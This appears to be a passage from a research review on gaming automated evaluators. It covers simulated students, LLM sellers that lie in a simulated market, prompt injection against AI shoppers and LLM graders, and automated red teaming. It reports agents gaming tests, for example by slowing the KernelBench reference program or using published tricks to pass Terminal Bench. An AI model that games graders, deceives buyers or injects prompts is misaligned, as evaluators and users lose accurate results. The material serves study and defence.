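A program that picks words from a case description has no medical knowledge. An LLM agent could produce a wider range of tricks, but it may have enough medical knowledge to answer correctly when it is supposed to be guessing. This matters for a test of gaming because a student who knows the answer has little reason to cheat.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, call this problem competence leakage. They studied simulated primary school pupils that teachers use to practise teaching. Each pupil has a profile of what it knows and misunderstands. For instance, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column would say that 52 − 27 is 35. If the model playing that child answers 25, or remarks that the method is wrong, its response doesn't fit the profile.

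The researchers analysed 130 conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one such breach. The simulated pupil used knowledge or methods it shouldn't have had in 67% of the breaches in a subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson and 37% in an addition lesson. Because every conversation contained a breach, these percentages don't show how often simulated pupils break character.

The researchers then repeated the teacher's questions that had led to known cases of leakage. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils in the subtraction and science lessons, leaked again in subtraction 62% of the time when it saw the question alone. The rate was between 70% and 90% when the earlier conversation was included, depending on how it was presented. For science, the rate rose from 22% to between 33% and 47%. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason harder slightly increased leakage in conversation.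 The exact rates are uncertain because language models judged most of the responses, and a human check of about 200 agreed with them 81% of the time. Still, a simulated student that passes a test with single questions may be much less convincing over a term of assignments.

Correcting simulated students makes the problem worse. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) found in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* that models tend to treat any sign of disapproval as a cue to drop the misconception and work out the answer again from their own knowledge. A bad mark is also a sign of disapproval, so after a zero on Edgenuity, an LLM pupil might get the next question right, while a real pupil might start looking for keywords. The simulated class would then appear to learn when a real class would game the grader.

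*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) instructed LLM examinees to fool an automated judge by writing vague answers, or by including several possible answers when unsure. The judges rated these answers as less correct than ordinary answers, though judges that scored on a continuous scale were much more lenient than judges that marked answers right or wrong. An examinee told to be vague may still know the answer and lose marks by hiding it, whereas a student who lists several answers out of ignorance has less to lose.

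#### Comparisons with real pupils

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct comparisons of simulated and real students. It compares what they said at the same point in tutoring conversations, looking at correctness, types of error and the role of each remark. Later papers cite it for systematic differences between the two groups. *StudentSim* (2026) mentions how often they solve the problem and what kinds of errors they make, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) adds how they learn. Both also cite a 2025 study in which teachers found LLM students too attentive and inconsistent, with unrealistic language and emotions.

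A more detailed profile doesn't necessarily make a simulated student more realistic. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* points out that profiles, past answers and test statistics each constrain a different part of a student's behaviour, and that only a comparison with real learners shows where the simulation is still wrong. Further training is more promising. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites evidence that it substantially improves simulated students, and *StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records.

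Using another language model to check simulated students for realism is risky. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation*, simulated students who struggle with studying. In one example, an LLM scorer gave a student 7 out of 10, accepting the student's explanation of contradictions in the profile. Human experts gave the same student 4, partly because the student was supposed to be easily distracted but denied being distracted in class. Almost half the simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019 had no formal check of realism at all, according to a review cited by Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025) in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*.

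The comparisons with real pupils are also about tutoring, where students have little to gain by fooling anyone. A model that perfectly reproduces children's subtraction errors could still predict poorly whether those children would paste keywords into an answer box.

### Learning from repeated marks

No published study appears to have simulated students who submit work to an automated grader, see their marks and change their tactics. The medical study generated all its responses in advance, so none of its simulated students could notice that a summary had worked and try another. The LLM students in Agent4Edu, a system that Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues describe, do store and reflect on their past exercises. But the system is designed to predict how a learner will answer an exercise, not how a learner will discover what a grader rewards.

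Feedback was important in the real cases. The mother in Los Angeles realised that a program was marking her son's work when his mark came back instantly, and Pearson's test takers changed templates after the old ones stopped working. A simulation without feedback can find the first trick people try, but not the one they switch to after it fails.

Such a test could ask questions about an invented country whose history appears only in a text written for the experiment. Agents that hadn't received the text couldn't know the answers, however capable the model was, so competence leakage would be much less of a problem. The grader could give full marks to any answer containing one of a few hidden keywords, as Edgenuity did, and return a mark after each answer. Researchers could count how many marks an agent received before it began pasting in the question or listing words, and check whether it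 went back to studying once they fixed the rule. Schoolchildren could take the same test, which would show whether the agents discovered the trick sooner than the children did and whether more of the agents were willing to use it.

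## Online sellers, reputation scores and AI shopping agents

Online sellers see their sales and ratings change from day to day, so they can learn what an evaluator rewards. Some simulations give artificial sellers the same kind of feedback. In some studies the evaluator is a reputation score, which influences which sellers buyers trust but is not an AI system. In others it is an AI shopping agent, a language model that chooses products for a customer.

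### A market where lying pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace called TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o plays ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. Each seller starts every round with $18 to spend on making items. The seller chooses each item's true quality, high or low, and the quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality, the seller's past ratings and a price that the platform fixes. After buying, they learn the true quality and give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers see after a delay.

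| Item | Cost to make | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

A seller who lies makes more profit on each item and can also make more items, because low-quality items are cheaper to produce. With $18, a seller can make four high-quality items for a profit of $16, or make nine low-quality items and pass them off as high-quality for a profit of $54.

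In a second version of the market, sellers can attach a refundable stake to a listing. The stake for a high-quality claim is $8. A buyer who receives a low-quality item can pay $1 to challenge the claim and then collects the $8, which turns the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a lie backed by a stake earns an average of

6 − 8p

This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale whenever p is above one in four.

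Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. Sellers made an average of 45.8 deceptive sales per run with ratings alone and 14.0 with the stake available. Total sales rose from 357 to about 462, so the deceptive share fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' combined profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' combined gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485. Deceptive sales varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 under ratings alone.

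The reported profits suggest that no seller ever lost a stake. In the version with stakes, the average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83 honest low-quality sales and 14 deceptive ones. If every deceptive sale brought in the full $6, the sellers would earn

364.6 × 4 + 83 × 1 + 14 × 6 = 1,625.4

which is exactly the reported figure. Unless the totals leave out penalties, either the lying sellers attached no stake or the buyers didn't challenge them.

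The stake was optional, and buyers bought every item on sale whether it had one or not. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller in such a market would go on lying without a stake. The agents' greater honesty therefore can't have come from the payoffs alone, and a real seller who noticed that the stake didn't affect sales would have no financial reason to become honest. Lei and colleagues calculate that the stake would work properly if buyers refused to buy any item advertised as high quality that lacked one, since honest sellers would then attach it and liars would find no customers.

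### What the sellers were told

Lei and colleagues conclude that LLM agents exploit weaknesses in reputation systems without being told to. Earlier research had shown that LLMs will deceive under some incentives, so the new claim is mainly that agents find the weaknesses themselves, and the study's design makes that hard to establish.

The prompt permits sellers to "advertise any quality regardless of your actual product quality". It also lists the profit from selling a low-quality item as a high-quality one, next to the profits from honest sales. An agent that lies in this market is choosing the most profitable of a few listed options.

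Lying was also the dominant strategy, meaning it paid more than honesty whatever the other sellers did. Because buyers bought everything, bad ratings did not reduce a seller's income. Lei and colleagues prove this and point out that the surprising result is how often the agents were honest. If every seller had followed the most profitable plan, they would have listed 900 false items per run, and the buyers had enough money for about 700 of them. The agents sold only 45.8 false items per run. One possible reason is that sellers were told in the prompt that some items might not sell and that a higher rating "may attract more buyers". Neither happened in the experiments, but an agent that believed these statements had a reason to protect its rating.

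The most striking result, that every seller planned to cheat before leaving the market, comes from a hypothetical question. In each round, the researchers asked every seller to imagine that this was the last round and that its reputation would then disappear. The seller could switch to low quality for maximum profit or remain honest, and all of them chose low quality every time. This was the correct answer, since the prompt gave them maximising profit as their only aim.

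Other questions also suggested the trick to the agents. The researchers told sellers that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews and asked whether they would like a new identity, and 63.4% of answers were yes. They also asked whether sellers would cut prices to build a reputation quickly, although sellers in this market can't set prices. The researchers kept the questions out of the agents' memories, so the questions can't have influenced later listings. The agents' behavior is better evidence than their answers. They took a new identity 10.6 times per run, and themes of deception became more common in their explanations of false listings in the last three rounds.

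The amount of lying also depended heavily on the set-up. In further runs, sellers could message each other, and each run began with news of higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. Deceptive sales under ratings alone then averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, although the researchers had expected the pressure to encourage fraud. The original runs averaged 45.8 under ratings alone and 14.0 with the stake. Because the new runs added both messaging and news, they can't show which one reduced deception. Adding the stake nearly eliminated deception in the runs about fees and debt, but barely changed it in the price war, from 9.8 to 8.0. The paper also reports 131.6 false items listed per run under ratings alone, nearly three times the 45.8, and doesn't explain the difference.

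#### Checking the simulation against an earlier one

Lei and colleagues argue that a simulation should reproduce known patterns before anyone uses it to explore new ones. They compare theirs with a 2025 experiment by a group that included Swapneel Mehta, who also worked on TruthMarketTwin. In that experiment too, sellers lied when ratings were the only check on them, and a stake reduced the lying.

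The principle is sound, but in the earlier experiment only the buyers were people, and the sellers were language models. The match therefore shows that LLM sellers behave similarly whether they face people or other LLMs, but not that human sellers would behave that way. Separate experiments with people, which Lei and colleagues also cite, found that participants who could back their statements with a stake shared more true information and less false information. This supports the idea of a stake but doesn't establish how large its effect would be in a marketplace.

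Human behaviour would matter less if the real sellers were also LLM agents, as in the future Lei and colleagues have in mind. A platform would then need to test the models its sellers actually use, but all the agents in these runs were GPT-4o.

### What eBay's sellers did

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed the feedback histories of real eBay sellers and found that they received more negative feedback just before leaving the site than their lifetime average. This matches the direction of the simulated sellers' answers about the last round, but it doesn't show that every seller cheats before leaving, or that all the extra complaints came from cheating. Some sellers may have left because their business was already going badly, and the study also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave.

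Ratings also had consequences on eBay that they lacked in TruthMarketTwin. When a seller received negative feedback for the first time, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster but did much less damage. A simulated marketplace could include this by making buyers avoid sellers after a first complaint. Ratings could not punish anyone in Lei and colleagues' market with ratings alone, so it probably exaggerates how much a stake would add on a site like eBay.

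In an earlier version of their eBay study, Cabral and Hortacsu used a theoretical model to suggest two more tactics. Sellers with bad records might leave and return under a new identity, as the simulated sellers did. Better sellers might build up good feedback by buying things before they start to sell. The seller agents in TruthMarketTwin could not do this because they can't buy.

### Simulated experts and human ones

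*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) allows a closer comparison with people. It uses GPT-5.1 to play both sides of a game that economists ran with human participants in 2011. The game simulates a market for expert services, such as car repairs, in which the customer can't tell which repair is necessary.

Four experts compete for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer is equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem, and only the expert knows which. The expert can provide a treatment that costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, or a cheap one that costs 2 and solves only minor problems. A customer gains 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it fails, but pays either way. A customer who stays out of the market receives 1.6. Experts can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a serious problem and, in some versions, by charging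 the high price for the cheap treatment.

Erlei and Meub varied two safeguards. One let customers recognise an expert they had visited before. The other let customers see which treatment they had received, so the expert had to charge the price for that treatment. The researchers also varied whether one sentence in the experts' instructions gave them a goal.

| Serious problems given the cheap treatment | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
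|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 73% | 99.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Customers recognise experts | 64% | 86.7% | 100% | 4.6% |
| Customers see the treatment | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0.2% |
| Both safeguards | 36% | 99.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

The two safeguards together halved this kind of cheating among people but made almost no difference among agents with no stated goal. A platform that tested them on these agents would have rejected safeguards that work on people.

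A test with LLM customers might even have made one safeguard look harmful. When human customers could see the treatment, the market achieved 34% of the possible gains from trade, up from 13%. With GPT-5.1 and no stated goal, the same change reduced the figure from 47% to 9%. Erlei and Meub suggest that LLM customers focus mainly on low prices and overlook what the prices reveal about an expert's incentives. An expert who earns more from the cheap treatment than from the expensive one has a reason to choose it every time, but the LLM customers still went to such experts if the price was low. They also tended to choose the cheapest offers, so an expert with any customers had about three, compared with 1.5 in the human markets.

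Mixing different kinds of agent would not solve the problem. Suppose 72.5% of experts behave like the selfish agents and the rest like the fair ones. With no safeguard, they would give the cheap treatment for about 73% of serious problems, the same as people did. With both safeguards, the figure would still be about 73%, twice the human rate. This calculation ignores how the two kinds of expert would affect each other in one market, but it shows why matching people's average behaviour isn't enough to test a remedy. When the rules change, the agents must also change their behaviour about as much as people do.

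In the human experiment, unlike the simulation, experts also received 1.6 if they stayed out. Erlei and Meub think this difference had little effect, since the simulated agents often ignored such alternatives and kept trading at a loss.

The rate of fraud also differs between simulations, even when cheating is the most profitable strategy in each. GPT-4o's sellers in TruthMarketTwin cheated in about 13% of sales, while GPT-5.1's selfish experts without safeguards cheated in every serious case. The models, games and prompts all differ, so it is impossible to say which accounts for the gap.

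### Rewriting a listing for an AI shopper

A language model that shops for someone is an evaluator that sellers can try to influence directly. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displays eight products at a time, based on real Amazon listings. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product suitable for a typical person.

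To test how a seller might respond, the researchers first recorded each model's choices in 200 trials per type of product, shuffling the products' positions each time. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave a second language model the shop page, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and asked it to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the AI shopper. They told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Finally, they repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, so only the description had changed.

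The rewritten product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Only six of the 24 combinations of product type and model showed a statistically significant change, with gains of between 9 and 23.6 points. If the averages weight each product type equally, these six account for about 90% of the total gain. A seller who tried this once would probably see no benefit, but one who could test many versions cheaply would sometimes find a large advantage.

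These rewrites are a mild case of gaming, because a clearer description can also help a shopper find what the customer needs. The study didn't measure whether customers ended up with better or worse products, and it changed only one seller's listing at a time. If all eight sellers had rewritten their descriptions, their average gain would have been zero, as with Baxi and colleagues' résumés.

#### Ratings and badges

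Allouah and colleagues also varied positions, prices, ratings and labels at random, and fitted a standard model of choice to the results. In this model, each product has an attractiveness U, and the probability that the shopper chooses product i is

exp(Uᵢ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. For GPT-4.1, each extra star in the average rating adds 8.3 to U. A rise of 0.1 stars therefore multiplies the odds of being chosen by e^0.83, or about 2.3, which takes a product from a 10% chance to about 20%.

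| Chance of choosing a product that starts at 10% | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Labelled "Overall Pick" by the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A tenth of a star thus added 5 to 10 percentage points, more than the average rewritten description did. Sellers can game ratings too, and an AI shopper that relies on ratings gives them a strong reason to collect false ones. The study didn't simulate this tactic.

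Position on the page also had large effects, but they differed between models. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product chosen 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose from the third and fourth. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce these effects. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A seller's trick, or a platform's defence against it, may therefore stop working when the developer updates the model.

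### False credentials and fast replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested more aggressive seller tactics than rewriting a truthful description. In its simulated market, AI assistants search for restaurants or building contractors for customers, exchange messages with the businesses' own AI agents, and pay for an order. To get a good result, an assistant must choose a business that offers everything the customer asked for at a low price.

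The researchers wrote manipulative text into some businesses' descriptions. One version made false claims about credentials, another made false claims about popularity, and a third made frightening claims about competitors. Two more versions used prompt injection, one mild and one strong. They then counted how many payments, out of a maximum of three, went to the manipulative business.

| AI assistant | Response to manipulation |
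|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually none |
| GPT-4.1 | Largely resistant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Largely resistant, but strong prompt injection won an average of 1.6 payments out of 3 among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Vulnerable to prompt injection and, to a lesser degree, to persuasion |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Vulnerable to prompt injection, false credentials and false popularity |

Prompt injection often redirected all of the vulnerable models' payments to the manipulative business. A marketplace can't choose which assistants its customers use, so a tactic that fails on the strongest models may still be profitable if enough customers use weaker ones.

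As in the résumé experiment, the researchers decided which business agents would cheat, and none of them learned from its results. Bansal and colleagues describe their market as static and suggest adding repeated interactions later.

The simulation also showed that assistants favored the first offer they received. They accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could exploit this by replying faster than its rivals, without lowering its prices or improving its service. Because this involves no deception, the usual checks for false claims or hidden instructions would not detect it.

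In the simulation, giving the assistants more businesses to choose from made matters worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations with unsuitable businesses produce more poor early offers, which the assistants then accept.

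The two shopping studies found different effects of position. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a product's position strongly affected what GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose, even when the products appeared as a plain text list. In Magentic Marketplace, the same two models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, wherever these appeared in the search results. This may be because the assistants there contacted businesses before choosing, so the order of the offers mattered more than the order of the search results. Whatever the reason, a shop owner can't assume that a model tested on one kind of page will behave the same way on another.

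### When the platform also gains from the bias

Platforms can also take advantage of an AI shopper. The platform decides the order of the products and which of them get badges, and it may earn more by favouring sellers who pay. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers who each learn what brings in the most profit, without ever communicating or agreeing on anything.

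The learners are simple Q-learning programs, like some of the dealers in the Nasdaq model. The AI shopper is a formula of the same type that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their data. It scores a product on its real merits, plus bonuses for a high position, a badge and a manipulative description. Affonso set the bonuses using published measurements, including those from Allouah and colleagues' shop. Each simulation lasts 20,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions. Consumers' benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

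| Who learns | Change in consumers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

When both sides learned, consumers lost more than twice the 17.4% expected from adding the two effects together. A platform that ranks by payment puts poor products in the positions the shopper favours most, and manipulative descriptions then make those products more likely to sell.

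Surprisingly, seller manipulation alone benefits consumers. Affonso attributes this to better sellers earning more per sale, which lets them afford more manipulation. But in the published payoff formula, sellers pay for higher positions and not for manipulation, so cost can't be the whole reason. Another likely reason is that manipulation works better in prominent positions. As long as the platform ranks by quality, the best products occupy those positions and gain the most from manipulation.

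This suggests that a platform can make seller manipulation fairly harmless by ranking products well. In Affonso's tests, sellers' learning still benefited consumers when payments had a weight of up to 0.67 in the ranking, but reduced consumers' benefit by 69.2% when payments alone determined the ranking. Affonso calls this a binary switch, but tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the harm might grow gradually.

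Several features of the model make exploitation more attractive than it might be in reality. The platform earns money only from sellers' payments, and it loses nothing by disappointing customers, because they always buy something and never go elsewhere after getting a bad product. The position bonuses are also much larger than the differences in quality and price. When Affonso removed the shopper's biases, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. The simulation can therefore show how known biases could combine, but it can't reveal a bias that nobody has measured, and its percentages don't forecast results for any real shop.

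### Tactics in real markets

Businesses have good reason to prepare for AI shoppers. OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025. According to Affonso, Amazon has reported that 250 million customers have used its shopping assistant, Rufus. Allouah and colleagues cite a Salesforce report in which 75% of retailers said AI agents would be essential by 2026, and an interview in which Walmart's chief technology officer urged companies to prepare for outside firms' shopping agents. These statements of intent and user counts don't show how many sellers have changed their listings to influence AI shoppers, or what they changed.

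Some of the simulated tactics are already used in other settings. False reviews are a familiar problem on sites where people do the shopping. Zhang and colleagues found hidden commands in a few real résumés, but the rate in résumés is a poor guide to the rate in product listings, because an applicant usually sends one résumé and risks losing the job. A seller with thousands of products could have a program alter every listing, track sales and undo the changes that don't increase them.

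A marketplace could use its own records to measure how sellers respond to AI shoppers. Most of what sellers do to influence these shoppers is visible in their listings, so the platform could compare listings from before and after it opened to AI shoppers and count rewritten descriptions, unsupported credentials and hidden text. It could also check whether reply times fell. If AI-assisted sales rose after a listing changed, but returns and complaints rose too, gaming would be a more likely explanation than a better product.

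## Automated red teaming

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the trick themselves. Baxi and colleagues wrote the sentence of self-praise, for example, and Bansal and colleagues wrote the false credentials. In automated red teaming, a program searches for tricks that work, including some that no researcher would have thought of.

### The search loop

The method began with tests of chatbots. Developers had been paying people to write test questions, which was expensive and limited their number and variety. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used a language model to write the questions instead. The chatbot answered them, and a classifier trained to detect offensive text scored the answers. This uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies.

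Later systems keep the same basic design. A generator proposes inputs, the target responds, a judge scores the responses, and the generator uses the scores to improve its next proposals. The improvement step can use reinforcement learning, or a language model can simply rewrite the best input so far.

An automated grader responds to each answer with a score, so the attacking program can immediately measure whether a change to the answer raised it. A judge then has to check whether the answer also improved, which is harder. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three language models to pass automated tests of computer work without doing the work. A judge classified about a quarter of the 4,848 passing attempts as legitimate solutions, so counting every pass as cheating would have overstated the number of successful attacks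 by about a third.

#### Variety as well as success

A generator rewarded only for successful attacks may keep repeating one trick with small changes. The method in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore also rewards inputs that differ from earlier ones. Rainbow Teaming (2024) keeps an archive of different kinds of attack and improves on them. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that groups similar inputs into "species" and uses these groups when choosing which inputs to modify and combine.

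Some recent searches target AI evaluators. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for unknown biases in AI judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) tests a marking rubric by writing poor answers that would score well, then revises the rubric to catch them and repeats. Its rubrics were 3.12 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative, averaged over nine test sets. Each rubric takes several rounds of calls to a language model, and any mistakes the judge makes can end up in the rubric.

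#### When the judge is wrong

An automated search for attacks can exploit flaws in the model that judges them. Rainbow Teaming's first version used a scoring model to decide which attacks had worked, and according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the search ended up finding attacks that fooled that model as well as the chatbot. In the curiosity study, none of the human participants could get a reply that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, which the researchers took as evidence that automation works well. But one of the replies the program elicited, a polite explanation that cats can't be friends with humans, scored 0.99. The participants may have done badly partly because they were looking for replies that were actually offensive.

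Researchers also use different methods to judge whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and chose eight methods to represent common practice, from matching refusal phrases to using GPT-4o as a judge with differently worded instructions. Success rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Random variation in an evaluator can look like a successful attack. *Veritas* (2026) audited graders of AI agents and counted a fault only after running an example against the real grader. On one benchmark graded by a language model, the verdict changed on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks. A red team should therefore submit unaltered answers twice as a control. People who can resubmit their work can also exploit this inconsistency by trying again.

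### People and machines against the same graders

*Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written and machine-refined attacks. Five language models marked 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions, in subjects such as chemistry and essay writing, with and without an added passage. The researchers wrote some passages by hand, without feedback from a grader, to imitate what a typical student could try.

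They also used an automated search. In each round, a language model wrote a passage, the program added it to a batch of practice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash marked them. If the average mark beat the previous best, the program kept the new passage and tried to refine it.

The hand-written passages generally worked better than the machine-refined one. On Gemini 3 Flash, they raised 84% to 91% of marks, depending on the set of questions. The machine-refined passage did worse, even though it had been refined against that model. The researchers suggest that a mark alone gives the search too little information, because it doesn't show why a passage failed. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither kind of passage raised more than 10% of marks, and in some subjects the average mark fell.

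But the machine-refined passages were harder to detect. The detector OSS-Guard caught 95.8% of answers with hand-written passages but only 6.5% of those with machine-refined ones. Another detector, PIGuard, caught 93.9% and 88.0%, respectively. A school that tested both detectors only on hand-written passages would have thought OSS-Guard was slightly better.

Anyone can write a passage by hand, but the search requires a grader that will mark many batches of practice answers, which a student sitting an exam doesn't have.

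*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight hand-designed attacks with seven search methods. A fixed template that combined several tricks was the most effective against all four AI judges in the main comparison. Its reported success rate of 94.55% is hard to interpret because an attack counts as successful if the judge's score rises relative to a separate measure of quality, so an attack that spoils an answer without changing its score would count. In a stricter test, the judge had to choose between a bad answer altered by the attack and a good one, and it failed to choose the good one 51.06% of the time.

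The searches had limited computing budgets and might have done better with larger ones. They were more useful against a commercial judge on Alibaba Cloud, where standard attacks had little effect but machine-optimised text combined with long additions raised scores substantially. Hand-written tricks may be enough against an evaluator until its owner blocks the obvious ones, after which a search becomes more valuable.

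In both studies, researchers wrote the manual attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed how 1,674 people tackled 30 security challenges, mostly by hand. Attempts that involved automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for purely manual ones. However, participants chose their own methods, and the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate.

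### The worst input and the usual one

A red team looks for the input that does the most damage, while a simulated population is meant to show what many different people would do. Suppose a trick works once in every hundred attempts. An automated red team that makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A job applicant who tries it once has a 1% chance of success and may be rejected if the employer notices. The red team would correctly report a weakness, but few applicants would have reason to use it.

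Red teams may also have information that ordinary users lack. Zhong and colleagues let their attacking model read the grader's code for KernelBench, a benchmark in which AI agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The model found a way to slow down the program used for comparison, which made its own program appear 93,862 times faster. A stronger model without access to the code never found this trick in 49 attempts. The trick is still not safe to ignore, since zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%.

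Giving the generator a range of personas doesn't turn it into a simulated population. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has a language model write attacks as people with different identities and backgrounds. This broadens the range of attacks, but the paper states that the method isn't designed to reproduce what such people would actually do. A successful search for attacks also doesn't show that anyone is using the search's methods. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found no machine-optimised text in their real résumés.

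The opposite mistake is to test only ordinary behaviour. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, examinees gained nothing by giving the right answer early and contradicting it later. This suggests that casual attempts fail, but a determined search might still succeed.

### Is a rare weakness worth fixing?

Defenders of red teaming can reply that a weakness may be worth fixing before anyone uses it, because one person can find it and publish it for everyone else. Pearson's test takers, for instance, got their templates from influencers and coaching companies.

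*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much published tricks help AI agents cheat. The researchers asked three agents to cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which agents operate a computer through typed commands. The tricks raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 43.5% to 88.2% and Claude Opus 5's from 69.9% to 95.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 23.2%. After the researchers moved the grader to a separate environment that the agents could not alter, all three did worse with the tricks than without them, perhaps because the tricks were out of date.

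Patching a grader to stop cheating can also make it reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues automated the patching with three language models: one attacks the grader, another patches it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the grader still accepts real solutions. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, this reduced a stronger model's success rate at cheating from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

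If 10,000 people faced such a grader and 1% tried to cheat, the repair would prevent about 22 undeserved passes but fail about 1,080 honest people who would otherwise have passed. If both mistakes matter equally, the repair is worthwhile only when more than about a third of people try to cheat. Zeng and colleagues' later version checks each patch more thoroughly. With Opus 5, it reduced cheating from 69.9% to 12.1% and honest passes only from 93.1% to 91.2%, which lowers the threshold to about 3%.

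A red team can measure the success rates used in this calculation, but the share of people who cheat has to come from records of real use or a good simulation. Publishing a trick could raise that share quickly, so an owner might prepare and test a repair that has serious drawbacks, then introduce it only if monitoring shows that the trick is spreading.

### Repairs that stop only the test

An evaluator that resists one attacker may still be vulnerable to others. In one of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench experiments, Gemini 3 Flash attacked the grader without seeing its code, and after two rounds of repairs its attacks no longer succeeded. The repairs also reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, from 76% to 20%. But Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 61% of the time both before and after the repairs. Testing only with Gemini models would have made the grader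 seem much safer than it was.

Letting the attacker read the code, and sharing repairs between tasks, eventually reduced the success rate of both stronger models to zero. But the grader also rejected every honest solution. The researchers had checked repairs against a single reference solution, which didn't use a standard method that many honest programs rely on. They had to relax two of the defences before the grader accepted honest solutions again.

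Repairs based on machine attacks also gave less protection against tricks that people devised. On Terminal Bench, the success rate of the stronger model's own attacks fell by more than half, but its success rate with eight tricks proposed by human researchers fell only from 50% to 39%.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether searching for attacks repeatedly helps. In one version, they collected up to 15 successful attacks and repaired the grader once. In the other, they searched for new attacks after every repair. The table shows how Opus 5 did against each grader.

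| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Cheating without help | Cheating with published tricks | Cheating after reading the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Moved, then repaired once | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Moved, then repaired repeatedly | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

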